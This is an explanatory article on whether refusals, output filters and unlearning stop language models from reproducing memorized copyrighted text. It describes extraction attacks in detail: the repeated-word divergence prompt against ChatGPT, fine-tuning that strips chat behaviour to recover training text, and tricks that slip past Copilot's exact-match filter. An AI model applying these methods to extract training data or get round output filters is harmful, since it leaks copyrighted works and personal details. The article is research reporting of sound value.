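# Do refusals remove a language model's ability to reproduce copyrighted text?

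## What it means for a model to contain a text, and where reproduction can be blocked

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on enormous collections of text. Much of that text is under copyright, including novels, newspaper articles and song lyrics. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage of its training text almost word for word. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint included examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of a Times article, continued with hundreds of words of the original. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) prints one of these outputs beside the article. The output has small differences, such as "medallions" where the Times had "cabs", and is missing a couple of sentences.

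Companies that sell access to such models mostly respond by trying to block reproduction. They train the model to decline requests for long copyrighted passages, run software that checks its output, and, when someone publishes a prompt that gets past both, change the product so that the prompt stops working. A user who asks for a chapter of a recent novel gets a refusal, but this doesn't show whether the model is unable to produce the chapter or just doesn't produce it when asked. The difference matters to courts and to authors who want their work removed from the model.

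### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At its core is a neural network, whose weights are a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the network's units influence one another. A program runs the text so far through the network to estimate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95%. If Poe's "The Raven" was also in the training text, a little of the probability goes to "midnight". A sampling procedure then picks one token according to these probabilities, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the process.

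The model's tokens are picked partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Low values favor the most likely tokens, and high values make the probabilities more even. Greedy sampling always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply.

The model generates text without looking up an original document. During training, the company's software runs passages through the network and adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. If this happens often enough with one passage, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct next word at each point, and ordinary generation reproduces the passage. Nobody can point to the particular weights that store it. Cooper and Grimmelmann's example is the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the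 End of the Universe*, where "regarded" follows "widely". That is a statistical pattern, and a model that has learned enough of these patterns has learned the text of the book.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions are widely used in the copyright debate. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. It is also extraction if the user was trying to get the copy. A later note, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs.

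A passage that a model regurgitates must have been in its weights, since it could not have come from anywhere else, but a model may never output a passage it has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, whose database holds full scans of the books, including the one snippet on every page and the one page in ten that it permanently withholds from search results.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization covers reconstruction by any means, including means that nobody has invented yet. This matches how we talk about other records. The scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE contained their text for nineteen centuries before anyone could read it without destroying them. A failed attempt to extract a passage therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it. They add that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something it was trained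 on.

Taken loosely, though, "by any means" would make everything a copy of everything. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times lawsuit by arguing that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the length to binary and then to English, you can find today's front page in it. Whether an object contains a text depends on where the information came from, and with the toothpick, all of it comes from the instructions for measuring. Cooper and Grimmelmann demonstrated the same error with ChatGPT. They gave it the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked it to repeat the words, which it did. It did equally well with a parody they had just written about the recipes of the Starlight Diner, which it could not have memorized. Extraction counts as evidence only when the output contains text that the prompt did not supply, and enough of it to rule out luck. Cooper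 gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

### Where a company can step in

Reproduction can be blocked at several points between the original book and the user's screen. The methods differ in whether they change the model's weights and whether they target the text stored there.

| Place | Does it alter the weights? | Does it target the stored text? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | It shapes them from the start | Yes, by keeping the text out |
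| Finished weights (unlearning, editing) | Yes | Yes, at least in intention |
| Trained refusal | Yes | No, it targets the reply to a kind of request |
| System prompt | No | No |
| Output filter | No | No, it acts on the generated copy |
| Terms of use | No | No, they bind the user |

Leaving a book out of the training data is the surest of these, but it is only possible before training. A company can search a dataset and delete a file, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no way to find and cut out one contained piece of information from a trained model. Short of full exclusion, a company can remove duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data. Bogen and colleagues also point out a limit of exclusion, which is that a model trained without any copyrighted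 pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. This is a much smaller worry for long verbatim prose, provided that the excluded book does not get back into the data through other people's quotations.

Altering the finished weights to block reproduction is called unlearning. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should reserve the term for producing a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data. Many methods called unlearning do less. Some lower the probability of chosen outputs, while others scramble the network's internal activity on chosen topics or replace one answer with another. Any of these might stop a model from reciting a text, but none guarantees that the text's influence is gone.

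Trained refusal is the easiest block to mistake for removing the text, because it changes the weights. After the main training, a company trains the model further to follow instructions and decline certain requests, which makes a reply such as "I can't reproduce that" more probable when someone asks for a chapter. The company can truthfully say that it retrained the model to stop reproducing the chapter, but the model may still contain it. Yoon and colleagues classify refusal training as alignment, meaning training toward a policy about what the model should output, rather than as unlearning. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe alignment as fairly brittle against determined users.

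The remaining places to block reproduction are outside the model. A system prompt is text that the company puts before the user's message, and it may include an instruction to avoid long quotations. It changes the model's output probabilities for that conversation only. Some companies also filter or rewrite the user's request before the model receives it. An output filter acts after the model has generated the passage or the start of it, so that text exists on the company's machines even though it doesn't reach the user's screen.

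Terms of use do not technically prevent a model from reproducing text. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pointed out that their terms forbid users to extract copyrighted text. Cooper and Grimmelmann find this unconvincing, arguing that a credit-card processor cannot excuse a data breach because the hacker was "adversarial".

One practical way to tell where a block sits is to check whether it still works when someone obtains the weights and runs them on their own computer, as anyone may with an openly released model. The effects of training data choices, edits to the weights and trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights. The company's system prompt and filter are separate from the weights and no longer apply. Its terms are also separate, though they may still apply legally.

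### Three states behind the same refusal

When a model does not produce a passage that a user asks for, it may never have learned the passage, the company may have removed the passage after the model learned it, or the model may still contain the passage but not output it. These cases can look identical to the user.

Testing only outputs will not reliably distinguish removal from suppression, and can make a model that refuses appear to have forgotten more than one that never saw the text. Yoon and colleagues note that researchers often score forgetting by how little a model's answers overlap with the original text. A model that never saw the text still gets some overlap because it makes reasonable guesses, while a model that refuses everything scores near zero. Removal should make a model resemble an otherwise identical one that never saw the text, so an overlap score well below that model's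 is a sign of suppression.

Image classifiers can retain information that unlearning methods appear to have removed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods whose success researchers had judged by outputs. The experimenters identified features in the middle layers of each network that corresponded to the supposedly forgotten category, then strengthened them while the network ran. With most of the methods, this restored much of the lost recognition. The study covered pictures and categories, so its results don't show how often the same holds for paragraphs of a novel. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), suppression is popular with people who work on language models because true removal may require changing all the weights, can damage the model's usefulness, and is hard to guarantee even then.

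It is much easier to prove that a model contains a passage than to prove that it doesn't. Extracting a long stretch of the passage once is enough to prove that the model contains it. To prove that it doesn't, a company would need training records showing that the text was never in the training data, or a comparison with a model retrained without it.

### The arithmetic of not starting

Since a model generates one token at a time, the probability that it recites a passage is a product:

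P(recitation) = P(starting) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(starting) is the chance that the reply opens with the beginning of the passage rather than an apology, a summary or anything else. Each p is the chance that the next token is correct, given that all earlier tokens were correct.

In an invented example, a passage runs for 50 tokens after its opening, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. Once the model has started the passage, it completes it with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.605. Before refusal training, the model starts the passage in response to 90% of requests, so it recites the whole thing with probability 0.9 × 0.605, about 0.54. Refusal training then cuts the chance of starting to 0.001 but leaves the 50 token probabilities unchanged. The probability of a full recitation falls to about 0.0006, or once in about 1,650 requests.

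In a second hypothetical model, an unlearning method has weakened the passage itself. The model still starts the passage 90% of the time, but it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.864, so its chance of reciting the whole passage is also about 0.0006. Counting recitations therefore can't distinguish the two models. If the opening words are already placed in the reply, however, the first model finishes the passage 60% of the time and the second about once in 1,500 attempts. This is one reason researchers like to supply the beginning of a text and see what follows. They need an interface that lets them write the start of the model's reply, since an opening placed in the user's message may just lead to another refusal.

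The example assumes that refusal training affects only the start. Real training adjusts weights across the network, and may well disrupt the continuations too or teach the model to stop partway through. How much it does so in a given model has to be measured.

A low probability also looks different to someone who can ask again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

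1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.001, about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of reproducing the text at least once. The hypothetical model above needs three attempts for the same chance before refusal training and around 3,800 after it. That many attempts would be an obstacle for a person typing into a chat window, but only a minor one for a script, unless the company limits the number of requests or notices the pattern.

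*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure of memorization on this formula. The usual test had been to give the model the start of a training passage, generate once with greedy sampling, and mark the passage as extractable or not. The paper shows how this test can miss a memorized passage, using an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. Greedy sampling matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy sampling chose the top-ranked one instead and never returned to the original text, and the test marked the passage as not extractable. With random sampling, the model produced the full 50-token ending 16.2% of the time, or about once every six tries on average.

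Hayes and colleagues also found that a tester who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need thousands of tries, and can get p from a single query by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. They checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the counts agreed with the calculation. Text from outside the training data took orders of magnitude more attempts to produce than training text, so the low probabilities they found for training text were not just noise.

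### Capability and propensity

The sentence "the model does not reproduce books" can be a claim about propensity, which is how often the model reproduces them in ordinary use. It can also be a claim about capability, which is what someone could extract from the model with a specified kind of access, method and budget.

Whether someone can extract a memorized passage depends heavily on their access to the model. A person using a chat window can only send prompts. A developer interface may also let them change the sampling settings or send thousands of requests, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Someone with the weights can read the model's probabilities directly and run it without any filters or instructions the product added. The same memorized passage can therefore be inaccessible to a chat user but easy to extract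 for someone with the weights.

The budget matters because, with unlimited attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random could reproduce any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a given 50-token passage is one in 10²⁵⁰ per attempt. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point with monkeys and typewriters, and conclude that a non-zero probability is too low a bar for saying that a model contains a text. The refusing model in the invented example has a far higher chance, six in ten thousand. At an invented price of one cent per attempt, its 3,800 attempts would cost $38. Cooper argues that an extraction result should always include its cost, since cost is a large part of what makes extraction practical or not. Hayes and colleagues suggest that defenders estimate how many attempts an attacker can afford and ensure that extraction takes more, if necessary by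 limiting the rate of requests. They decline to name an acceptable number, because a leaked private detail calls for more caution than a leaked stock phrase.

When companies defend themselves, they usually talk about propensity, or how often their models reproduce text in ordinary use. OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" in its response to the Times. Anthropic told a court that typical users do not ask its Claude models for existing song lyrics, which they can find more easily on the web. Either claim may be true, but the evidence is in usage logs that the companies hold and outsiders cannot inspect, as Cooper and Grimmelmann complain. Even if a model never reproduced a text in ordinary use, that would not settle whether its weights contain the text.

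### The argument over copies

The companies have also denied that the weights contain copies of the training data. In August 2023, the US Copyright Office asked for public comments on AI training and copyright in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). OpenAI replied that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google replied that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, in any format. The Decoder reported that Meta took a similar position. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade group, disagreed, telling the same inquiry that models retain the expressive content of the works they are trained on and can memorize it.

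The two company quotations come from *AI's Memorization Crisis*, a January 2026 article in The Atlantic in which Alex Reisner argues that both statements are false. His main evidence was a new experiment in which researchers extracted long passages of books from four commercial models. Reisner thinks this proves that the copies exist and undermines the industry's favorite metaphor, that models learn as people do. He prefers the metaphor of "lossy compression", which JPEG files use to store a slightly degraded version of a photograph.

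On a narrow reading, the companies are right. Hayes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that models do not "contain" bit-wise or code-wise copies of their training data, but add that a model has memorized an example if someone can induce it to generate a very close copy. Cooper co-wrote both that paper and the essay with Grimmelmann, and the two positions are compatible. No part of the weight file reads as a book's first chapter, but the bytes of a JPEG don't look like a photograph either, and people still say that the photograph is in the file. The statements by OpenAI and Google were true but irrelevant if they meant only that the text is not there in legible form, and wrong about at least some texts if they meant that nobody could extract it.

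Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI in such cases, told Reisner he was unsure whether the book itself is inside the model or the model is "a set of instructions" for producing the book on request. Technically, these descriptions differ only in wording, because instructions that produce one particular novel, and that the user did not supply, meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization. The distinction may still matter a great deal in law. Reisner notes that plaintiffs could ask for the model's destruction if a court found that it contained actual copies.

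In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law scholar Matthew Sag responds to Reisner by name, granting that "compression" is technically accurate but calling it thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song by fixed rules, whereas a language model retains some works nearly verbatim and only the gist, or less, of others. Repeated texts are more likely to be retained, and timing in training can matter, but beyond these generalities nobody can predict how much of a given work a model will keep. Finding one book in the weights therefore does not show that the other books in the training data are there too.

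Some figures that Reisner's side often cites support Sag's argument here. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, claimed that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Elsewhere he put the number of images at two billion, which leaves about one byte per image, too little to store one pixel in normal color. The file can hold near-copies of a few images only if it holds almost nothing specific about most of the others. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already qualified the JPEG comparison in this way, saying that some parts of the picture are sharp and others badly blurred. Reisner is right about the books that were extracted, but as Sag argues, those books don't establish what the model retained of the others.

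Sag holds that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, depends on whether memorization "finds its way into production", meaning into what customers receive, rather than on what the weights contain. On that view, a refusal or a filter could provide most of the support for a fair use defense even if the model still contained every word of the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that courts might excuse copying inside a system, provided the copies stay there.

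## ChatGPT's repeated-word failure in 2023 and the fix that followed

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that ChatGPT sometimes produced very odd output when asked to repeat a word. At the end of the month he and his colleagues compared some of this output with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found long passages that matched word for word. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30, waited the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for repairs, and published on November 28. Soon afterwards, people who tried such prompts on ChatGPT got a warning or a refusal.

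The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Its failure is weak evidence about current chatbots, although *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting book text from four newer models by other means. The case still matters because outsiders could test the model before the patch, test the patch, and then look for the same text using a method the patch didn't cover.

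### A model that passed the standard tests

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began with the usual test for memorized text. They prompted a range of models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and measured the share of output tokens that fell within runs of at least 50 tokens also found in a large collection of web text. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share was 0.02% of 50 million generated tokens, lower than even the 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small open model. The share was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a close relative of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation.

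Asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly revealed memorization that the researchers' earlier results had almost entirely missed. After some hundreds of repetitions, the model often stopped repeating the word and generated unrelated text, which the researchers call divergence. A small part of that text came verbatim from its training data, and the share of copied tokens rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

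The researchers can only guess at the cause. During training, companies join many documents into one sequence with a marker between them, and the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. Long repetition may have a similar effect, making the model act as if no conversation had taken place. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the internal signals for a repeated token did become more like those for the start-of-text marker. But LLaMA 7B produced no training text when it diverged, so this might explain why ChatGPT stopped acting as an assistant, but not why it then recited training text.

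Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the 1,000 longest strings they had already extracted from it. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each string and checked whether it supplied the rest. ChatGPT did so exactly in 3.5% of cases, while the instruct model succeeded in 75% when given the same openings. This standard test would therefore have missed over nine in ten passages that ChatGPT had already produced.

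Trained refusals may not explain all of that gap. A chat product puts the user's words in a conversation format, so the model begins a new reply instead of continuing the user's sentence. Given the start of a memorized passage about the BBC, ChatGPT replied that the user had not provided complete information about the number of staff, neither reciting the passage nor refusing to. The two models are also related but not identical, and OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's base model, the version before it was trained to follow instructions or refuse. Still, the chat model had produced the strings, so its low score can't mean that it hadn't memorized them.

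Ordinary use had not exposed the problem either. The researchers estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, apparently without noticing that it could emit training data at such a rate. Several people found the same trick by accident in early August 2023, but they took the output for nonsense or at least did not recognize where it came from.

### Matching the output, and where the 50-token rule comes from

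OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the researchers merged four large public training datasets into a nine-terabyte substitute. They built a sorted index of this text, which let a program look up a string much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Building the index and running every search took three weeks on one large machine.

A short match could be a coincidence, so the 2023 paper set a threshold of 50 tokens. To choose it, the researchers looked for overlaps between existing training text and news articles written after that text was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers. Earlier tests had commonly used the same number, giving a model 50 tokens of a passage and checking the next 50. The later conference version, *Scalable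 Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), cites only that convention for the threshold.

The threshold does not establish whether 50 tokens of a given work are enough to matter in copyright law. The prompt in this experiment supplied only one word, so the model could not have copied the passages from it.

The count is probably too low. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 samples of output and found 150 on the web, but only 70 of those also appeared in their own collection.

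The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees, or at most two cents each. The 2025 version of the paper reports 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. Others included all of "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the contact details of real people, and a good deal of boilerplate such as software licences and alphabetical lists of countries. An attacker could not choose what came out, so the method was useless for reading a particular novel. The researchers also estimated that a bigger budget might yield a gigabyte of training text, but this is a rough guess because they assumed that extraction from ChatGPT would follow the same curve as extraction from a much smaller open model.

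### What OpenAI changed

The evidence about the patch comes mostly from people who retried the request. In December 2023, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT flagged the request as a breach of its terms and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* described a similar warning but noted that OpenAI's terms did not explicitly forbid such requests. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* reported that Business Insider got only an apology. A policy warning suggests a check in the product around the model. An apology could come from new refusal training, an added line in the system prompt, or how the model happened to answer that day.

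Better evidence comes from Dropbox, a file-storage company that used OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report that in early January 2024 OpenAI's developer interface rejected prompts with the kind of repetition the 2023 paper had described. The Dropbox team found that the interface still accepted a variation, and that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then produced what looked like training text. They told OpenAI on January 24, and by January 29 the interface rejected the variation too.

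GPT-3.5's output matched four sentences of a software manual, but the longest unbroken match was 43 tokens, so this evidence is weak under the 50-token rule. GPT-4 produced a dozen verses of Genesis in wording very close to a 2016 translation. This is stronger evidence of memorization, though it is not surprising that a model would memorize parts of the Bible. OpenAI confirmed that both outputs were extractions of training data.

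### The exploit and the vulnerability

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post the researchers published alongside the 2023 paper, borrows a distinction from computer security between a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit, which is a particular attack on it. Suppose a website pastes whatever visitors type straight into its database commands. A visitor can then type a command that deletes a table. The owner can stop that attack by blocking any input that contains the words of the command, but other wordings will work because the site still pastes visitors' input into its commands.

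The repeated-word request to ChatGPT exploited two vulnerabilities that the researchers identify: language models can diverge, and they memorize training data. They suggest that a company could patch the exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them, but that neither would fix the vulnerabilities.

This seems right, but divergence and memorization need separate fixes. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 open models, and all of them diverged, but the models whose output they checked for training text rarely produced any. LLaMA 65B did so in under 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and the output contained text from only 23 training documents. A company could stop divergence completely while leaving every memorized passage in the weights, or, in principle, remove the passages and still have a model that diverges into nonsense.

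A filter on prompts leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training the model to refuse repetitive requests would have changed the weights, but without targeting the memorized text. To remove that text, OpenAI would have had to find the affected passages in its training data and train the model not to reproduce them, or retrain from scratch on cleaner data. Retraining might not have helped much, though. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 1.3 million distinct 50-token strings from each of two versions of the open model Pythia 6.9B, even though one had been trained on data with duplicate documents removed.

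Outsiders would have had difficulty detecting such a change. While the product rejected the request, they could not see how the model would have responded. Comparing token probabilities for the extracted passages before and after the patch would have helped, but OpenAI's interface did not report them for gpt-3.5-turbo. Even a drop in those probabilities would have been ambiguous, since companies also update their models for unrelated reasons.

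Outsiders could look for a request that the filter missed, and the Dropbox result shows that in January 2024 the models still diverged and could still produce training text. The rejections came from the interface, they affected two different models, and OpenAI blocked the missed requests within five days of the report, which also suggests software in front of the model. OpenAI may have retrained the models as well, but if so, the retraining had not removed the weakness by that January.

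### Fine-tuning around the patch

A second method used fine-tuning instead of repetitive requests. OpenAI let customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo, and in a 2024 blog post, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, described using this service to extract pieces of New York Times articles. Cooper, another co-author of that paper, explains that the aim was to disable the training that made the model behave as a chatbot, so that it would more readily produce what it had memorized earlier.

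Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples that taught it to continue a text instead of answering it, at a cost of about $3. The share of its replies to random Wikipedia snippets that contained a memorized run of 50 tokens rose from 0.29% to 23.7%. The examples in that experiment were passages from the repeated-word attack. With ordinary documents from The Pile, the figure was 10.2%. The researchers also checked whether the model was repeating its new training examples, and in the 23.7% experiment no 50-token run in the output came from them.

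The researchers held back some of the passages they had extracted with the repeated-word request and gave a fine-tuned model the openings. The model produced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. The weights that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning therefore still contained text that the repeated-word request had extracted. Chat users may have been getting different weights after the patch, and testing one dated version before and after it would give clearer evidence. But if the patch was a prompt filter, as the Dropbox evidence suggests, it could not have removed text from either set of weights.

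The same paper also reports a test of Llama 2, for which Meta released both the base model and the chat version. The largest base model produced memorized text in 9.6% of 1,000 attempts and the chat version in none. Fine-tuning the chat version raised the rate to 3.7%, so it had retained at least some of the text. It's less clear why the rate stayed below the base model's. Chat training may have damaged some of the memorized passages, or the fine-tuning may have undone only part of the suppression. The researchers think stronger attacks could plausibly recover more.

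For the news articles, the researchers supplied the title and first 400 characters and counted how often the model continued with the exact words of the original. Fine-tuned GPT-4, to which they had special research access, reproduced portions of many articles that the Times had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It did less well on randomly chosen Times articles from the same period. We would expect this gap if the Times had picked articles it already knew the model could reproduce, which is a reason not to apply the success rate on those articles to the whole archive.

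Cooper points out that fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the public uses. The experiments are evidence about what the original weights contained, and tell us little about how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would have received a Times article. (Cooper also disputes the main measurements in a much larger fine-tuning study of books from 2026.)

The researchers could not report the same news test for fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo because its output stopped after a few tokens whenever the text belonged to an article in the lawsuit. They took this to be the work of a filter, and they found no such filter on fine-tuned GPT-4. Customers could apparently use fine-tuning to remove gpt-3.5-turbo's chatbot behavior, but not a check that OpenAI ran on its output.

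## Filters that compare output with known text

The check that cut off copies of Times articles probably compared generated text with stored text that OpenAI didn't want the model to reproduce. Unlike the block on repeated-word requests, this kind of filter works regardless of the request, so it can stop a copy produced by a prompt nobody has thought of yet, if the copy is close enough to the stored text.

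### How the comparison works

The company first cuts the protected texts into short overlapping sequences. If each sequence is ten tokens long, the first covers tokens 1 to 10, the second covers tokens 2 to 11, and so on. The sequences go into an index that a program can search almost instantly. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such an index for The Pile in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. The Pile takes up about 800 gigabytes and the index only 1.6, partly because the researchers kept only repeated sequences, the ones models are most likely to memorize.

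They also saved space with a Bloom filter, which records sequences without storing their words. It is a long row of bits, all zero at first. To add a sequence, a program feeds it to several formulas, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a sequence later, the program computes the positions again and checks whether all of those bits are one. This never misses a sequence that someone added. It does sometimes report a sequence that nobody added, because other sequences happen to have set the same bits. For N sequences and a false-alarm rate f, the number of bits needed is

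−N × ln f / (ln 2)²

At the researchers' false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter uses about 9.6 bits per sequence, less than two letters of plain text. But a 200-token reply contains 191 ten-token sequences, so it has about an 85% chance of at least one false alarm.

A filter that looks for short matching sequences catches more copying, but it also flags stock phrases and long names such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". Requiring longer matches reduces these false positives but lets more short copies through.

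The program can check the output after the model has finished or while it is still generating. If the program waits, it can withhold the reply, cut it short or have the model try again. But a model that has firmly memorized a passage may produce the same text every time, leaving the user with nothing. Ippolito and colleagues checked each token before adding it to the reply. If a token would have completed a sequence in the index, their program set its probability to zero, so the model produced a different token. With this method, which they call MemFree, the user gets a full reply with any blocked tokens replaced.

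GitHub and Google both run filters that withhold text. GitHub's is part of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company let users block suggestions that match 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring whitespace (roughly 25 words of ordinary English). GitHub (2023) later let users see matching suggestions along with the repositories that contain the code. According to its current documentation, GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index, refreshed every few months, of all public repositories on its site.

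Google's filter covers its Gemini models. A developer who sends a request through Google's interface normally gets back the generated text and a "finish reason", a code for why generation ended. When the code is RECITATION, the text may be missing. Google's developer reference page *Generating content* defines recited passages as ones from copyrighted material in the model's training data. Google Cloud describes the stop more vaguely, as a response to "unauthorized citations". Neither definition specifies how long a match must be to trigger the stop. The stop was still in use in June 2026, when a developer posted a log of empty replies under the title *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*.

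### What gets past an exact match

Suppose an index holds six-word sequences, and a protected novel contains the invented sentence "The lamplighter counted eleven windows before rain put out his match." A model that has memorized the sentence generates the first five words, and "before" is by far the most probable next word. But "before" would complete a sequence in the index, so the program blocks it and the model generates the next most probable word, "until." The output is "The lamplighter counted eleven windows until rain put out his match."

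The original has eleven words, so it contains six sequences of six words, and all of them include the sixth word. Changing that one word removes every match, although the other ten words are still the novelist's. The program won't change another word until the model has produced five more of the novelist's words in a row and is about to add a sixth. If the model returns to the original after each substitution, a filter with match length n changes about one word in n, so with n = 10 about nine-tenths of the text gets through.

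Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model trained on The Pile. Without a filter, the model completed more than 12,000 test passages exactly. With MemFree it completed four, all of them too rare in the training data to be in the index. But in most replies the filter made fewer than five substitutions in 50 tokens. The researchers also measured similarity with BLEU, which scores overlap in short word sequences and gives identical texts a 1. Filtered replies scored around 0.6 for models of all sizes, a substantial reduction. Many replies were well away from the original, but others remained close copies, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

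Copilot's filter had similar gaps, although GitHub said at the time that it would also catch "near matches". With blocking switched on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers put a comment mark at the start of each line, it produced the whole function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it produced the function with those names. Sometimes they didn't need a trick. When they gave Copilot the start of a common software license, it continued the text with odd capitals and small errors, and the filter didn't block it.

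Some of these gaps are easy to close. For example, a filter can ignore capitals and punctuation when it compares texts. Catching renamed variables or reworded sentences requires a looser comparison, which will also block more text that nobody copied. GitHub may have improved its filter since 2022, but any filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a copy with regular small changes.

### What a recitation stop reveals

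None of these filters changes the model. GPT-Neo had the same weights when it completed 12,000 passages exactly and when it completed four. Copilot users can turn blocking off in their settings. GitHub tells customers that the filter checks responses after the model produces them, and truncates or discards those that fail. Google Cloud says that Gemini's responses are also filtered after the model generates them, and that when one is blocked, the developer receives a finish reason without the content.

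A recitation stop is better evidence of memorization than a refusal, because the filter can only match text that the model has generated. A model can refuse to recite a book even if it has never learned it.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) encountered these stops when they prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with plot summaries of passages from books. They often got an empty reply with the RECITATION code, the book's title, and a start and end index. The titles included *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Liu and colleagues conclude that Google keeps copies of these works in the system that runs the model, as well as in the weights.

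Google needs some record made from the text of *Twilight* to match a reply to it and return the title. That record could be an index of coded sequences, each labeled with a title, rather than readable text. Someone might still be able to reconstruct the book from it. A person who knew nine consecutive tokens could try every token in the vocabulary as the tenth until one matched, then move along by one token and repeat. If the index gave almost no false matches, this would recover the text. With a false-match rate of 1% and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step would also produce about 500 wrong candidates. So whether the index amounts to a copy depends on details that outsiders don't have.

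Google defines the start and end indices as the limits, in bytes, of the matching segment in the model's response, so they don't show where in the book the passage is. The record may come from web pages rather than from a file of the book. On Google's developer forum, Halas reported in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* that the stops cited Halas's own website, which Halas was trying to translate. Martin_Phee reported in *RECITATION just started out the blue* that a stop cited a patent application during the processing of public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Google has full scans of many books for Google Books, but these stops don't show that the filter uses them.

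These complaints also show that a stop is good evidence of memorization only if the prompt didn't contain the matching text. Both developers had supplied the text, so the reply could match it without memorization. Another forum thread, *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, includes reports of similar trouble with code that a user wanted Gemini to tidy up, and with transcripts of audio in which a syllable repeats for a long time.

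Liu and colleagues' prompts mostly meet that condition because they contained summaries rather than passages, although the summaries often shared exact phrases with the books. The stops are fairly strong evidence that Gemini had generated text from the named books, but they do not show how much, because the replies were empty and the match length is unknown. A reply that is not stopped is much weaker evidence that a model has not memorized a book, since the book may not be in the index or the model may have generated different text that time. According to the same forum thread, a prompt that triggers a stop may go through on a second try.

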